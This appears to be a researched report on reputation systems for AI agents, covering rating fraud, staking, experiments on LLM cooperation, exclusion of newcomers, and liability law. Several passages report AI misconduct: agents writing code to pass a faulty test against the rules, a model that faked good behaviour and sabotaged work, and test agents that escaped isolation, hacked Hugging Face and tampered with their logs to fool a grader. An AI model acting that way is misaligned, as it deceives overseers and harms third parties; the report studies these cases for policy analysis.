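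A cap on each rater's influence would limit the effect of repeat ratings, such as the 1,181 that one account on Base gave the same agent. Raters could get around the cap by opening more accounts, so Xiong and colleagues suggest capping the influence of each funder or group of accounts instead. If the score-keeper used funding trails to group accounts, 400 honest customers who funded their accounts from one exchange would share a single rater's influence. Checking who controls each account would be fairer to them but would cost more and reveal more about them.

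Weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation, as EigenTrust does, would give new accounts almost no influence. But no established system for scoring raters exists yet on ERC-8004.

A reputation system could also make raters pay more for more influence, for example by requiring a stake that they lose if a dispute shows they lied. This deters mass fraud, but it also deters honest complaints. A firm that received £60 of wrong bolts gains little by reporting them, and is unlikely to deposit £50 and risk a dispute. Weighting ratings by how much each rater has spent avoids the deposit but gives large customers most of the influence.

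Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, instead limit how much a cheat can steal with a false reputation. Each party states how much money it would trust another with. A payment goes through only if a chain of such trust connects the payer to the recipient with enough unused capacity. If honest parties together trust a cheat's accounts with £20, no more than £20 of honest parties' money is at risk at any moment, however many accounts the cheat adds and however highly they rate one another. A good or neutral report after a payment frees the capacity it used, while a bad report removes that capacity permanently.

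That gives cheats a reason to use up the trust between honest parties by filing false complaints. To do so, they must first pay honest sellers. If chains can have at most five links, every £1 they pay can destroy at most £4 of that trust. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. The system still needs a set of trusted accounts to start from, and it costs about $0.04 to $0.21 per payment. That cost is reasonable for a £60 order but expensive for agents that charge a few cents per task.

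Remedies based on payments don't work for ratings of the delivery robot, because the pedestrians it obstructs never paid for anything. A rule that only customers may rate would exclude the people with the most to complain about. The city could instead check each complaint against the robot's location log, and count it if the robot was at the reported place and time. The operator keeps the log, so the permit would need to give the city access to it and set penalties for altering it.

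## Whether losing reputation changes what an agent does

Even if the purchasing agent's record belongs to the right agent and every rating in it is honest, the record deters misconduct only if whoever controls the agent's behaviour expects to lose more than they gain by cheating, and acts on that expectation. Economic models can estimate the loss, and experiments with AI agents can test whether the agents respond to it.

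### How many people have to check the record

*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gives a condition for cooperation among strangers, q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's reputation. A simple case is a large group where strangers meet in pairs and one can help the other. Helping takes c from the helper and gives the recipient b, and everyone is helper and recipient equally often. People help unless they know that the recipient has refused to help others.

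Someone who stops helping saves c each time they refuse, but loses b whenever a potential helper knows about the refusal. That happens with probability q, so the average loss is qb. Refusing leaves them worse off when qb > c, and dividing both sides by b gives the condition q > c/b.

The purchasing agent's operator can make a similar comparison. Suppose a supplier pays the operator £20 to steer an order its way, and each bad report can lose the operator one later customer, worth £50 in profit. Steering is profitable unless more than 40% of later customers check the record. If customers notice only half of the steered orders, more than 80% must check. If they notice fewer than 40%, steering is profitable even when everyone checks.

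### What an operator gains and loses by cheating

The model by Gatta and colleagues extends this comparison over multiple periods. In each period, the operator can either work honestly and earn a fee, or steal some of the money customers entrusted to it and start again from a worse position.

Income today is worth more than income later, so the model multiplies future income by a discount factor for each period of delay. Suppose the operator earns £10 a period and its discount factor is 0.95. Its business is then worth 10 + 9.50 + 9.03 and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.95), or £200. Suppose also that a fresh name is worth £150, about the same as losing all income for five or six periods and then recovering fully. Cheating pays if

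gain > £50 + re-entry cost + stake

If an operator has posted no stake and can re-enter for free, it profits from any theft above £50. An operator that earns £10 a period at a 2% commission handles £500 of its customers' money in that period, so the threat of losing its reputation is far too weak to deter theft.

A better record can increase the operator's incentive to steal. Suppose it doubles the agent's business to £1,000 a period, while a fresh name is still worth £150. The established name is now worth £400, so the operator would lose £250 by swapping it for a fresh one, instead of £50. But the operator can also steal £1,000 instead of £500, so the gain from stealing has grown by £500 while the loss has grown by only £200.

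Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger when reputations change slowly. Without a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

θ(1 − β) > f

where θ is the share of the money that the operator can steal, β is the discount factor and f is the fee. In the example, 1 × 0.05 is greater than 0.02, so temptation grows. With a fee of 10% it would shrink. It would also shrink with a discount factor of 0.99, which is more realistic for a busy agent whose next customer arrives soon. A marketplace can lower θ by holding payments until the goods arrive.

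The loss also depends on what the score-keeper does after a theft. In the researchers' simulations, business is proportional to the square root of the score times the length of the record, both measured from 0 to 1. An agent with 0.9 on each loses about 5% of its business if the score-keeper treats a theft as one more bad rating with a weight of 0.1, and about 99% if it has to start again with almost no record. Forcing cheats to start again generally reduced the range of situations in which cheating was profitable, so a theft should count for much more than an ordinary complaint.

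### What stakes add and what they cost

In the first example, the operator could steal £500 and would lose £50 in future business, so a stake of £450 would be enough if tying up the money cost nothing. If the operator could have earned 1% a period on that money elsewhere, the stake costs it £4.50 a period, almost half its income. Its honest business is then worth less, so it has less to lose by stealing. The stake therefore has to rise to about £474, if a fresh name is still worth three quarters as much as the established one.

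In Gatta and colleagues' model, larger stakes generally reduce cheating. But when tying up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for the busiest agents. In the simplest version of the model, a larger stake never makes unprofitable cheating profitable, as long as the fee exceeds the cost of tying up the stake. If that cost exceeds the fee, honest operators lose money on every order, and the researchers leave open whether cheating would then increase.

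Stakes can also make honest work worse. In the model, an honest operator spends money on quality because better reviews bring in more business later. A stake makes that business less profitable, so the operator spends less on quality. The purchasing agent's operator might pay for one check of each bolt's grade instead of two. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suggest that the score-keeper could invest the deposit and pay the operator a return.

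### RepuNet and cooperation among 20 agents

Most operators can make such calculations, at least roughly. Several experiments have tested whether AI agents also respond to reputation. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a reputation system called RepuNet for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. They told some agents to put their own interests first and others to care about the group, with ten of each in the first scenario.

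After each meeting, an agent wrote short descriptions of its partner's reputation and its own, each with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner, and it decided whether to stay connected.

The first scenario was a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 5 and the other got nothing. In the second scenario, agents decided whether to join a programme to save electricity. Joining helped the community but was inconvenient for the agents. In the third, one agent invested money with another, the money doubled, and the second agent either kept to the agreed split or broke it.

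The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged across five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip alone helped somewhat, but the written reputations helped much more. In the prisoner's dilemma, two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25% respectively without it.

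These results don't show that the agents feared losing their reputations. Agents could drop bad partners, so some of the improvement may come from selection. Each agent also wrote a description of its own reputation, and a model that has just described itself as trustworthy may cooperate to stay consistent with it.

### Gossip and the value of the future

A better test of deterrence is to vary what an agent can lose. Zhu, Lin and colleagues did this with eight models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). In their main game, nine agents met in pairs for 36 rounds, and no pair met twice. In each pair, one agent could give up 1 point to give the other 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

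The researchers told the agents how much to discount future points, and whether the game had a fixed end or went on indefinitely. In theory, cooperation can benefit an agent only if there are messages, no known last round and a discount factor of at least c/b, which is 1/5 here. The table shows how often agents cooperated. The first and last columns use a discount factor of 0.99.

| Model | No messages | Messages, factor 0.1 | Messages, factor 0.5 | Messages, factor 0.99 | Messages, known last round |
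|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

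DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. They cooperated when a bad reputation would hurt them enough later, and otherwise almost never did. This is good evidence that a model can respond to a reputational threat. It also means the threat fails when an agent knows its work is about to end.

GPT-4o mini cooperated nearly every time once there were messages, even when cooperating wasn't to its advantage. Ren and colleagues used this model for their main experiments, so deterrence may explain little of the high cooperation rates they found.

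Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. High-quality goods cost sellers more to make, and buyers could post reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With o4-mini, the share was already 82% without reviews and hardly changed. With GPT-4o mini, it rose only from 0% to 13%.

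The researchers then added an agent that always refused to help. The others helped it less and less as reports about it spread. In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two.

Both studies assume that agents keep their names and configurations, and Zhu and colleagues' tests had at most two attackers. Their instructions also told agents to care only about their own long-term payoff and warned them that messages could affect how others treated them later. An operator could give its purchasing agent similar instructions, but the experiments don't show that an agent told only to buy bolts would protect its reputation.

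### Agents that break a rule to get work accepted

An agent may also care more about getting its work accepted than about following a rule. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which many agents did.

In the basic task, agents wrote code, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

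When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, many apparently because the prospect of acceptance outweighed the rule.

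A rule alone may not be enough to control what an agent does, and a bad record will probably deter the agent only if it expects customers to notice what it did. If a purchasing agent expects the firm it buys for to accept any bolt that fits, an instruction to buy the right grade may not stop it from buying a cheaper one.

### The argument that punishment can't reach an agent

Hu and colleagues think that sanctions cannot discipline an AI agent at all. A model's weights are normally fixed once training ends, so losing a customer doesn't change them. A model can adapt within a conversation, but the effect may disappear when the conversation ends. Developers can give an agent a separate memory, but the agent's operator can erase or edit that memory.

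They illustrate this with a "virtual jail". If an operator adds a note to an agent's context saying that it has been punished, the agent may apologize and promise to do better, but the note stops affecting the agent once the operator clears the context. They also cite studies in which language models failed to develop stable strategies over repeated games.

Hu and colleagues then consider four traditional reasons for punishment. They argue that punishment can't deter an agent that carries no expectations from one session to the next, and that retribution makes no sense if the agent can't suffer. They add that removing an offender achieves little when its operator can start an identical copy in seconds, and that an agent with fixed weights can't reform through experience. In a survey they cite, 3,559 people tended to want AI systems punished while recognising that this would achieve neither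 deterrence nor retribution.

There are at least four replies, and their strength depends partly on whether anyone owns the agent.

**The operator bears the loss.** If the engineering firm stops using the purchasing agent, the agent's operator loses commission and can rewrite the instructions or switch to another model. The agent's behavior can then change even though the old model learned nothing. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the company also paused freeway driving in its other US markets, although none of its cars had experienced a punishment.

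The reply is weaker when agents hire other agents. If a purchasing agent hires a shipping agent, which hires a customs agent that falsifies a form, the purchasing agent's operator may take the blame for something it could neither see nor control. That operator can still stop using the shipping agent, so the loss can pass down the chain if each operator knows whom its agents hired. The reply fails completely for an agent with no owner. Hu and colleagues report that some agents on blockchains already control their own wallets.

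**The agent can reason about consequences.** An agent can be deterred by a punishment it expects but has never experienced. Many people avoid crime because they know about prison, although they have never been there. The models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had fixed weights, yet several cooperated much more when the future mattered more.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the agents without their notes on their own earlier reasoning, but still let them read the public messages. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated at least 97% of the time, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether. An agent may therefore still be deterred after its private memory is erased, as long as the model is capable enough and can see the public record.

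This reply works for an owned agent if its operator gives the agent the record and a reason to care about it. It could also work for an ownerless agent that needs future business, which is the assumption behind Lopez's credit record for AI systems.

A developer could train its model on the complaints about wrong bolts in an agent's record. The next version might then make fewer mistakes, and the improvement would reach every copy. Hu and colleagues object that retraining is a technical process, not moral growth. That matters for whether the agent deserves blame, but retraining could still help the firm get the right bolts.

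A more serious problem is that training can teach a model to raise its score by any means. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to fake good behaviour in tests and to sabotage work. Developers should therefore train on complaints they have verified, for example by measuring bolt grades, and not on raw ratings. Operators that rent a model usually can't change its weights, so they depend on its developer to retrain it. An ownerless agent may have no developer willing to do so. Future models might keep learning while in use, but Hu and colleagues warn that their behaviour would then change continuously, which would make old records less informative.

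**Reputation helps customers choose between agents even if it doesn't deter bad behavior.** This is the most reliable reply for owned agents, because a firm can avoid a badly rated agent regardless of how its operator or model reacts to the rating. It also partly answers the objection about identical copies, because customers can reject every copy if the record follows the configuration or the operator.

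Selection is also the best available use of reputation for ownerless agents, but customers and computing companies need a way to recognise one that returns under another name. Otherwise, they can only limit what they entrust to any agent they don't know, including honest newcomers.

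## Who is shut out by a reputation system

Customers can protect themselves from unknown agents by hiring only agents with good records. If every customer does this, a new agent gets no work and so never gets a record. A market might penalize newcomers on purpose to discourage agents from escaping bad records by taking new names, but honest newcomers can also lose out simply because nobody has data about them.

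*Anduin* (2026) proposes rating agents by who has paid them. A buyer's ratings are based on the choices of other buyers who have used some of the same agents, so a newly listed agent has no rating until one of those buyers hires it. A new buyer sees no ratings before its first payment and may have to start from a list of approved agents, in which case whoever compiles the list decides which new agents get a chance.

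Newcomers wait longer to build a reputation when more of them share the available work. Suppose a marketplace reserves 100 orders a week for agents without a record. With 100 agents, each gets one order a week, and ten good orders bring it to a beta score of 0.92 in ten weeks. With 1,000 agents, reaching the same score takes almost two years. Because agents are easy to create, long queues are likely.

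Good newcomers can establish themselves in a market quickly under favourable conditions. *Holos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which one excellent agent and one weak agent joined after 500 rounds. Over the next 500 rounds, the excellent newcomer got significantly more work than the other agents, while the weak one's credit soon fell. But only two agents joined, and the result depends on the system giving newcomers some work and judging it accurately.

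### Who bears the cost

Unlike a large company, a small developer has no established name under which to launch a new agent. The developer can cut prices instead, but under a bidding formula like AgentCity's the cut has to be steep. Few individuals can afford to work at a loss for months, as a company with investors can.

Open-source projects also have difficulty building a reputation when each user's copy of an agent has a separate record. If a thousand firms each run the same free purchasing agent under their own identifiers and place five orders each, the software has completed 5,000 orders, but no record contains more than five. Somebody would have to verify that all the copies have the same configuration before combining their records, and a volunteer project may have no money to pay for that or to put up a stake.

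A reputation system can also shut out the agent's user. Someone who can't afford a well-known agent may use a free one to book train tickets. If the booking site rejects agents without a record, that person has to book by hand. A blind person who relies on the agent because the site is hard to use may not be able to book at all.

### Adults without a credit score

Consumer credit shows how many people a mature reputation system can leave out. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit file in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) cut that figure to 13.5 million, because the earlier data had omitted files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

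| Share of US adults | 2010, original estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A file but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly reclassified people from having no file to having a file without a score. The estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 barely changed, from 19.3% to 18.4%.

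By 2020 the share had fallen to 12.5%, or about 32 million people. Of these, 7 million had no file and 25 million had a file that the scoring model couldn't use, figures that the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) also gives. About 15 million of the unusable files showed no recent activity, and about 10 million contained too little information.

Kambara and Luce do not break these figures down by race, age or income. The 2015 report found that Black and Hispanic adults and people in poor neighbourhoods were more likely to lack a score, but it relied on data that the bureau has since corrected. The CFPB's *New research report on the geography of credit invisibility* notes that creditworthy people can struggle to borrow only because they have no score. AI agents could face this problem repeatedly if score-keepers reset an agent's record every time its model changes.

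### Discrimination in ratings

People who do get rated may get lower ratings for the same work. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* summarises a study of nearly 70,000 observations from a home services platform. Customers gave non-White workers five stars less often than White workers. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned.

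The platform then replaced the five stars with a thumbs up or down, without announcing the change beforehand. The racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared. The platform did not assign the two scales at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. But the researchers also ran online experiments, in which people reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality tended to give non-White workers low ratings on the five-star scale. This bias had less effect on the two-point scale. The study covered only male workers.

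Customers rarely see the person behind an AI agent, but they may see the operator's name, country or language, and prejudice about these could affect their ratings. A score-keeper can leave less room for prejudice by asking a factual question, such as whether the bolts delivered matched the order, instead of asking for a star rating. A yes-or-no answer contains less detail than a star rating, but separate questions about grade, quantity and delivery date could restore some of it.

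### Records inherited from others

An honest agent can also be shut out because of others' bad record. Websites often judge visitors by their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. These addresses are scarce, so many internet providers have hundreds or thousands of customers share one. If a website blocks an address because one customer sent spam, the other customers lose access too.

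Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users* (2025), compared IP addresses shared by many users with other addresses at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. The median share of requests that Cloudflare classed as automated was almost the same for shared addresses (4.8%) as for others (4.7%), and the mean was lower for shared addresses (7% compared with 13.1%). Yet websites restricted traffic from shared addresses three times as often, probably because many ordinary users together look like one very busy visitor. Address sharing is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia, so these restrictions fall more heavily on people in poorer countries. The study was not about AI agents, but agents that run on rented computers may also share addresses.

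In *Anduin*, agents that share a payment account end up with one combined history. Giving each agent its own key would separate their histories, but would also make it easier for an operator to abandon a bad record.

A shared model is a better reason for suspicion than a shared address, because agents built on the same model may have the same faults. A score-keeper could treat each new agent as if it had already handled ten orders at its model's average success rate. Under the beta formula, an agent whose model averages 80% would start at 0.75 instead of 0.5, which would help an honest newcomer. If the model averages 40%, the agent would start at 0.42, and twenty perfect orders would raise it to only 0.78, compared with 0.95 for an agent that started at 0.5. If its developer had fixed the model's weaknesses with better instructions, customers would take longer to find out.

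### From an agent's score to a person's score

When an agent works for only one person, its score can effectively become that person's score. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a future scenario in which this happens in a welfare system. They know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents this way.

In the scenario, a citizen's agent applies for a benefit such as housing support. The authority's agent estimates the risk of fraud from data such as the applicant's postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity even if the agent has no ethnicity data. It labels the applicant "high risk" and sends the label, without the underlying data, to other authorities. Their agents use similar data, reach similar conclusions and treat the agreement as confirmation that the label is right.

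The applicant then faces more checks and longer delays. Applying for fewer benefits may not help, because the system may infer that people need less support. If the applicant's agent learns to word its requests more carefully, the authorities' agents may treat that as suspicious too. People who depend on public services can't easily keep their agents separate from their other data, as wealthier people can.

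The early steps have a precedent in SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its risk assessments to other agencies, and did not tell the people concerned. A Dutch court ruled it unlawful in 2020. The later steps, in which agents develop shared norms that exclude people, are speculative, because SyRI did not consist of agents that learn from one another. The ruling also suggests that courts can interrupt the process, provided someone finds out and sues.

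### The EU ban on social scoring

The European Union has banned some AI-based social scoring since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the ban, which applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
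3. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is unjustified, is disproportionate to the behaviour, or occurs in a social context unrelated to the one where the data originated.

The EU's ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments, even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a city withdraws benefits from residents for minor faults such as returning library books late. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

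The ban does not normally cover ratings of the purchasing agent's orders, because the agent is not a person. It usually does not cover a score for the company that operates the agent either, unless the score combines judgements of individual people and directly affects them. The guidelines also exclude ordinary customer ratings of drivers and hosts, unless an AI system combines those ratings with other information to evaluate the person in a way that meets all the ban's conditions.

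The ban can apply when an agent's score is used against the person behind it. Suppose a self-employed buyer runs a single purchasing agent, and a letting company's AI system refuses them a flat because the agent cancelled too many orders. The system has judged a person's conduct and penalised it in an unrelated context, so the ban probably applies. If customers instead stop giving the agent urgent orders, the buyer also loses income, but the ban probably doesn't apply, because the penalty is related to the conduct and probably proportionate.

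The ban might not cover a letting company that used a simple formula instead of AI, or a blacklist that officials compiled by hand, as in China. Data protection law could still apply to both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had yet announced any enforcement of the ban.

### The AI AGENT Act

A US bill would give people a right to use agents on large platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, covered consumer platforms with more than 50 million US users. They would have to let a person's agent shop, post and manage account settings "on the same terms as a user".

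Under the draft, anyone who provides an agent must first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including people who run one only for themselves. A platform may refuse an agent if its provider is unregistered, if its user has withdrawn consent, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or if it fails the platform's privacy and security standards. The platform must then explain the refusal and give the provider time to correct the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal to the FTC. Newcomers would benefit because the draft does not list a short record as a reason for refusal.

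Startups would probably still be at a disadvantage under the *AI AGENT Act*, although the summary from Senator Warner's office says they will compete "on equal terms" with the biggest technology companies. Platforms could charge fees for heavy use, which large companies can more easily afford. Smaller sites would have no duty to admit anyone, so a bolt supplier could still reject every agent with fewer than a hundred orders.

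The draft also leaves unclear whether "agent" means one person's copy or the whole product. If it means the product, people who use a popular open-source agent honestly could lose access because others used it for fraud.

### Ways to let newcomers in

A marketplace can reserve trial tasks for newcomers, much as EigenTrust does for peers with a score of zero. The trials have to be small, because a cheat can return for more under new names. It could steal £5,000 by taking a hundred trials worth £50 each. Test orders with known answers avoid this risk, but newcomers may have to do them unpaid. Fixed requirements are also harder for small operators to meet. California requires 100,000 test miles before commercial service, which is 200 miles per car for a company with 500 cars but 20,000 per car for a company with five.

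Newcomers could offer a stake in place of a record, but this favours operators with money, and customers may trust an agent with more than its stake covers. Zhang and colleagues instead let a new seller pay a non-refundable fee to a trusted account, within that account's budget. A seller that pays £200 can then receive up to £200 in payments at a time, without anyone's individual approval. A cheat that steals £200 only recovers its fee, but an honest operator on a 2% commission must handle £10,000 of orders to earn it back.

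Newcomers could enter more easily if an established operator vouched for them and lost some of its own reputation if the new agent cheated. This favours developers with connections, and operators could sell recommendations or vouch for accomplices. Limiting how many agents each operator can vouch for would reduce this fraud but also make honest recommendations harder to get.

Letting old faults expire helps operators that have corrected them, but if faults expire after a fixed time, a cheat can wait for its record to clear. An operator with ten agents can rest the one with the bad record and keep earning from the other nine, while a developer with only one agent loses all its income. If faults instead expire after a certain number of good orders, the developer can clear its agent's record, provided somebody hires the agent. Good records should expire more slowly than faults, or agents that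 work only occasionally will be left with stale records, like the 15 million Americans with stale credit files.

*AgentReputation* gives an agent separate scores for separate purposes, so mistakes in one kind of work don't ruin its chances in another. But the agent then becomes a newcomer whenever it tries something different, and one expelled from buying bolts for cheating can start negotiating leases with a clean record. The score-keeper could count proven theft in every score, and ordinary mistakes only in the score for the work where they occurred. The purchasing agent would then lose lease work for stealing a payment, but not for misreading a bolt's metric thread size.

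## Who answers for the agent's harm and for errors in the score

An agent with a good enough record to get work can still do harm, and the record can be wrong. These failures hurt different people. If the purchasing agent orders weak bolts and a £30,000 machine breaks, the engineering firm needs someone to pay for the machine. If the score-keeper files another agent's fraud under the purchasing agent's name, the operator needs someone to correct the entry and perhaps compensate it for lost orders.

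### Whether a score shifts blame from the operator

Hu and colleagues expect scores to make it harder to get compensation for harm. Customers will entrust more to a highly rated agent, so they will lose more when it fails. Blame will then fall on the score instead of the operator. They also warn of "governance theater", in which the mere existence of ratings reduces the pressure for stricter controls.

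A reputation score could help an operator avoid liability under some liability rules, though the sources cite no case in which one has. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). Under strict liability, an agent's score makes no difference to who pays. Under negligence, the purchasing agent's operator could argue that it took reasonable care by hiring a shipping agent rated 0.95. If a court agreed and the shipping agent's operator had disappeared, the victim would get no compensation.

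It is also unclear what counts as reasonable care when people can't keep up with an agent. Chris Painter, who heads the AI testing organisation METR, told a US Senate hearing that agents work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

An agent's record can help a victim prove that its operator was negligent. If forty customers have already reported getting the wrong bolts, the operator can't claim that the forty-first bad order was a surprise. But a court would need the reports themselves, because a score of 0.93 doesn't show what the operator knew or when.

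### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI shows how liability can work when the agents' owner is known. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the state's complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

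IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

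The penalties might be tiny. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim for damages.

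OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blamed the company rather than its software, calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Customer ratings could hardly have warned Hugging Face, because one of the two models involved was unreleased and Hugging Face had not hired either. A record of OpenAI's earlier incidents would have been more useful, but OpenAI held most of that information.

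A lawsuit can bring such information out. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. An early settlement could prevent that. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

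Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

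A developer with 80 logged incidents could hardly plead ignorance under this bill. But because liability depends on what a developer had reason to know, developers might prefer to keep fewer logs. The logs also have to be genuine. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill, would have the US standards agency write standards for tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

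Another way to get companies to disclose more is to offer them immunity from liability in return for outside audits and openness, which ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls the "carrot". But anyone harmed by an audited agent would then bear the loss unless somebody else paid. This would be close to the shift of blame that Hu and colleagues fear, with an audit certificate in place of a score.

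The Accountability Act covers only hacking. For the broken machine, the engineering firm would have to rely on its contract with the operator or on general liability law. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue developers over defective designs, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

Contracts can also decide who pays. One large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If a fault in a rented model makes the purchasing agent misread a thread, the agent's operator might bear the whole loss, even though only the provider can repair the model. Such terms normally bind only those who agreed to them, so a pedestrian injured by a robot could still sue the model's developer.

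### Insurance and the value of pooled records

A court order to pay £30,000 doesn't help the victim if the operator has no money. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason. A similar rule for agents would protect victims, and premiums would give operators a reason to be careful. But Hu and colleagues point out that insurers don't yet have the data to price the risk.

Reputation records could supply some of that data, but one agent's record is too short. Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 900 orders without a serious loss. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of such losses could be as high as about 3 in 900, or 1 in 300. If each loss costs £30,000, the insurer might have to charge £100 an order, while the operator earns only £10 in commission on a £500 order. If insurers pooled the records of a thousand similar agents and found nine such losses in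 900,000 orders, the expected cost would be 30p an order.

Pooling risk works less well if the agents share a model. One bad update could then make hundreds of them order the wrong bolts in the same week, and the insurer would face all the claims at once. Insurers would need to know which model each agent used, as well as how often it failed.

### Agents with no traceable owner

Lopez accepts that liability can work when an agent has an owner, and asks what happens when an agent has none. In a hypothetical case, an agent called Lucy opens a wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez knows of no documented system like this but sees no technical obstacle to one. The Agent Name Service can't help in such a case, because it traces an agent to whoever registered it.

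Lopez rejects two common responses, destroying such systems and waiting until researchers can tell whether they are sentient, which may never happen. If there is nobody to sue, Lopez's credit record would at least give the system standing of its own to lose.

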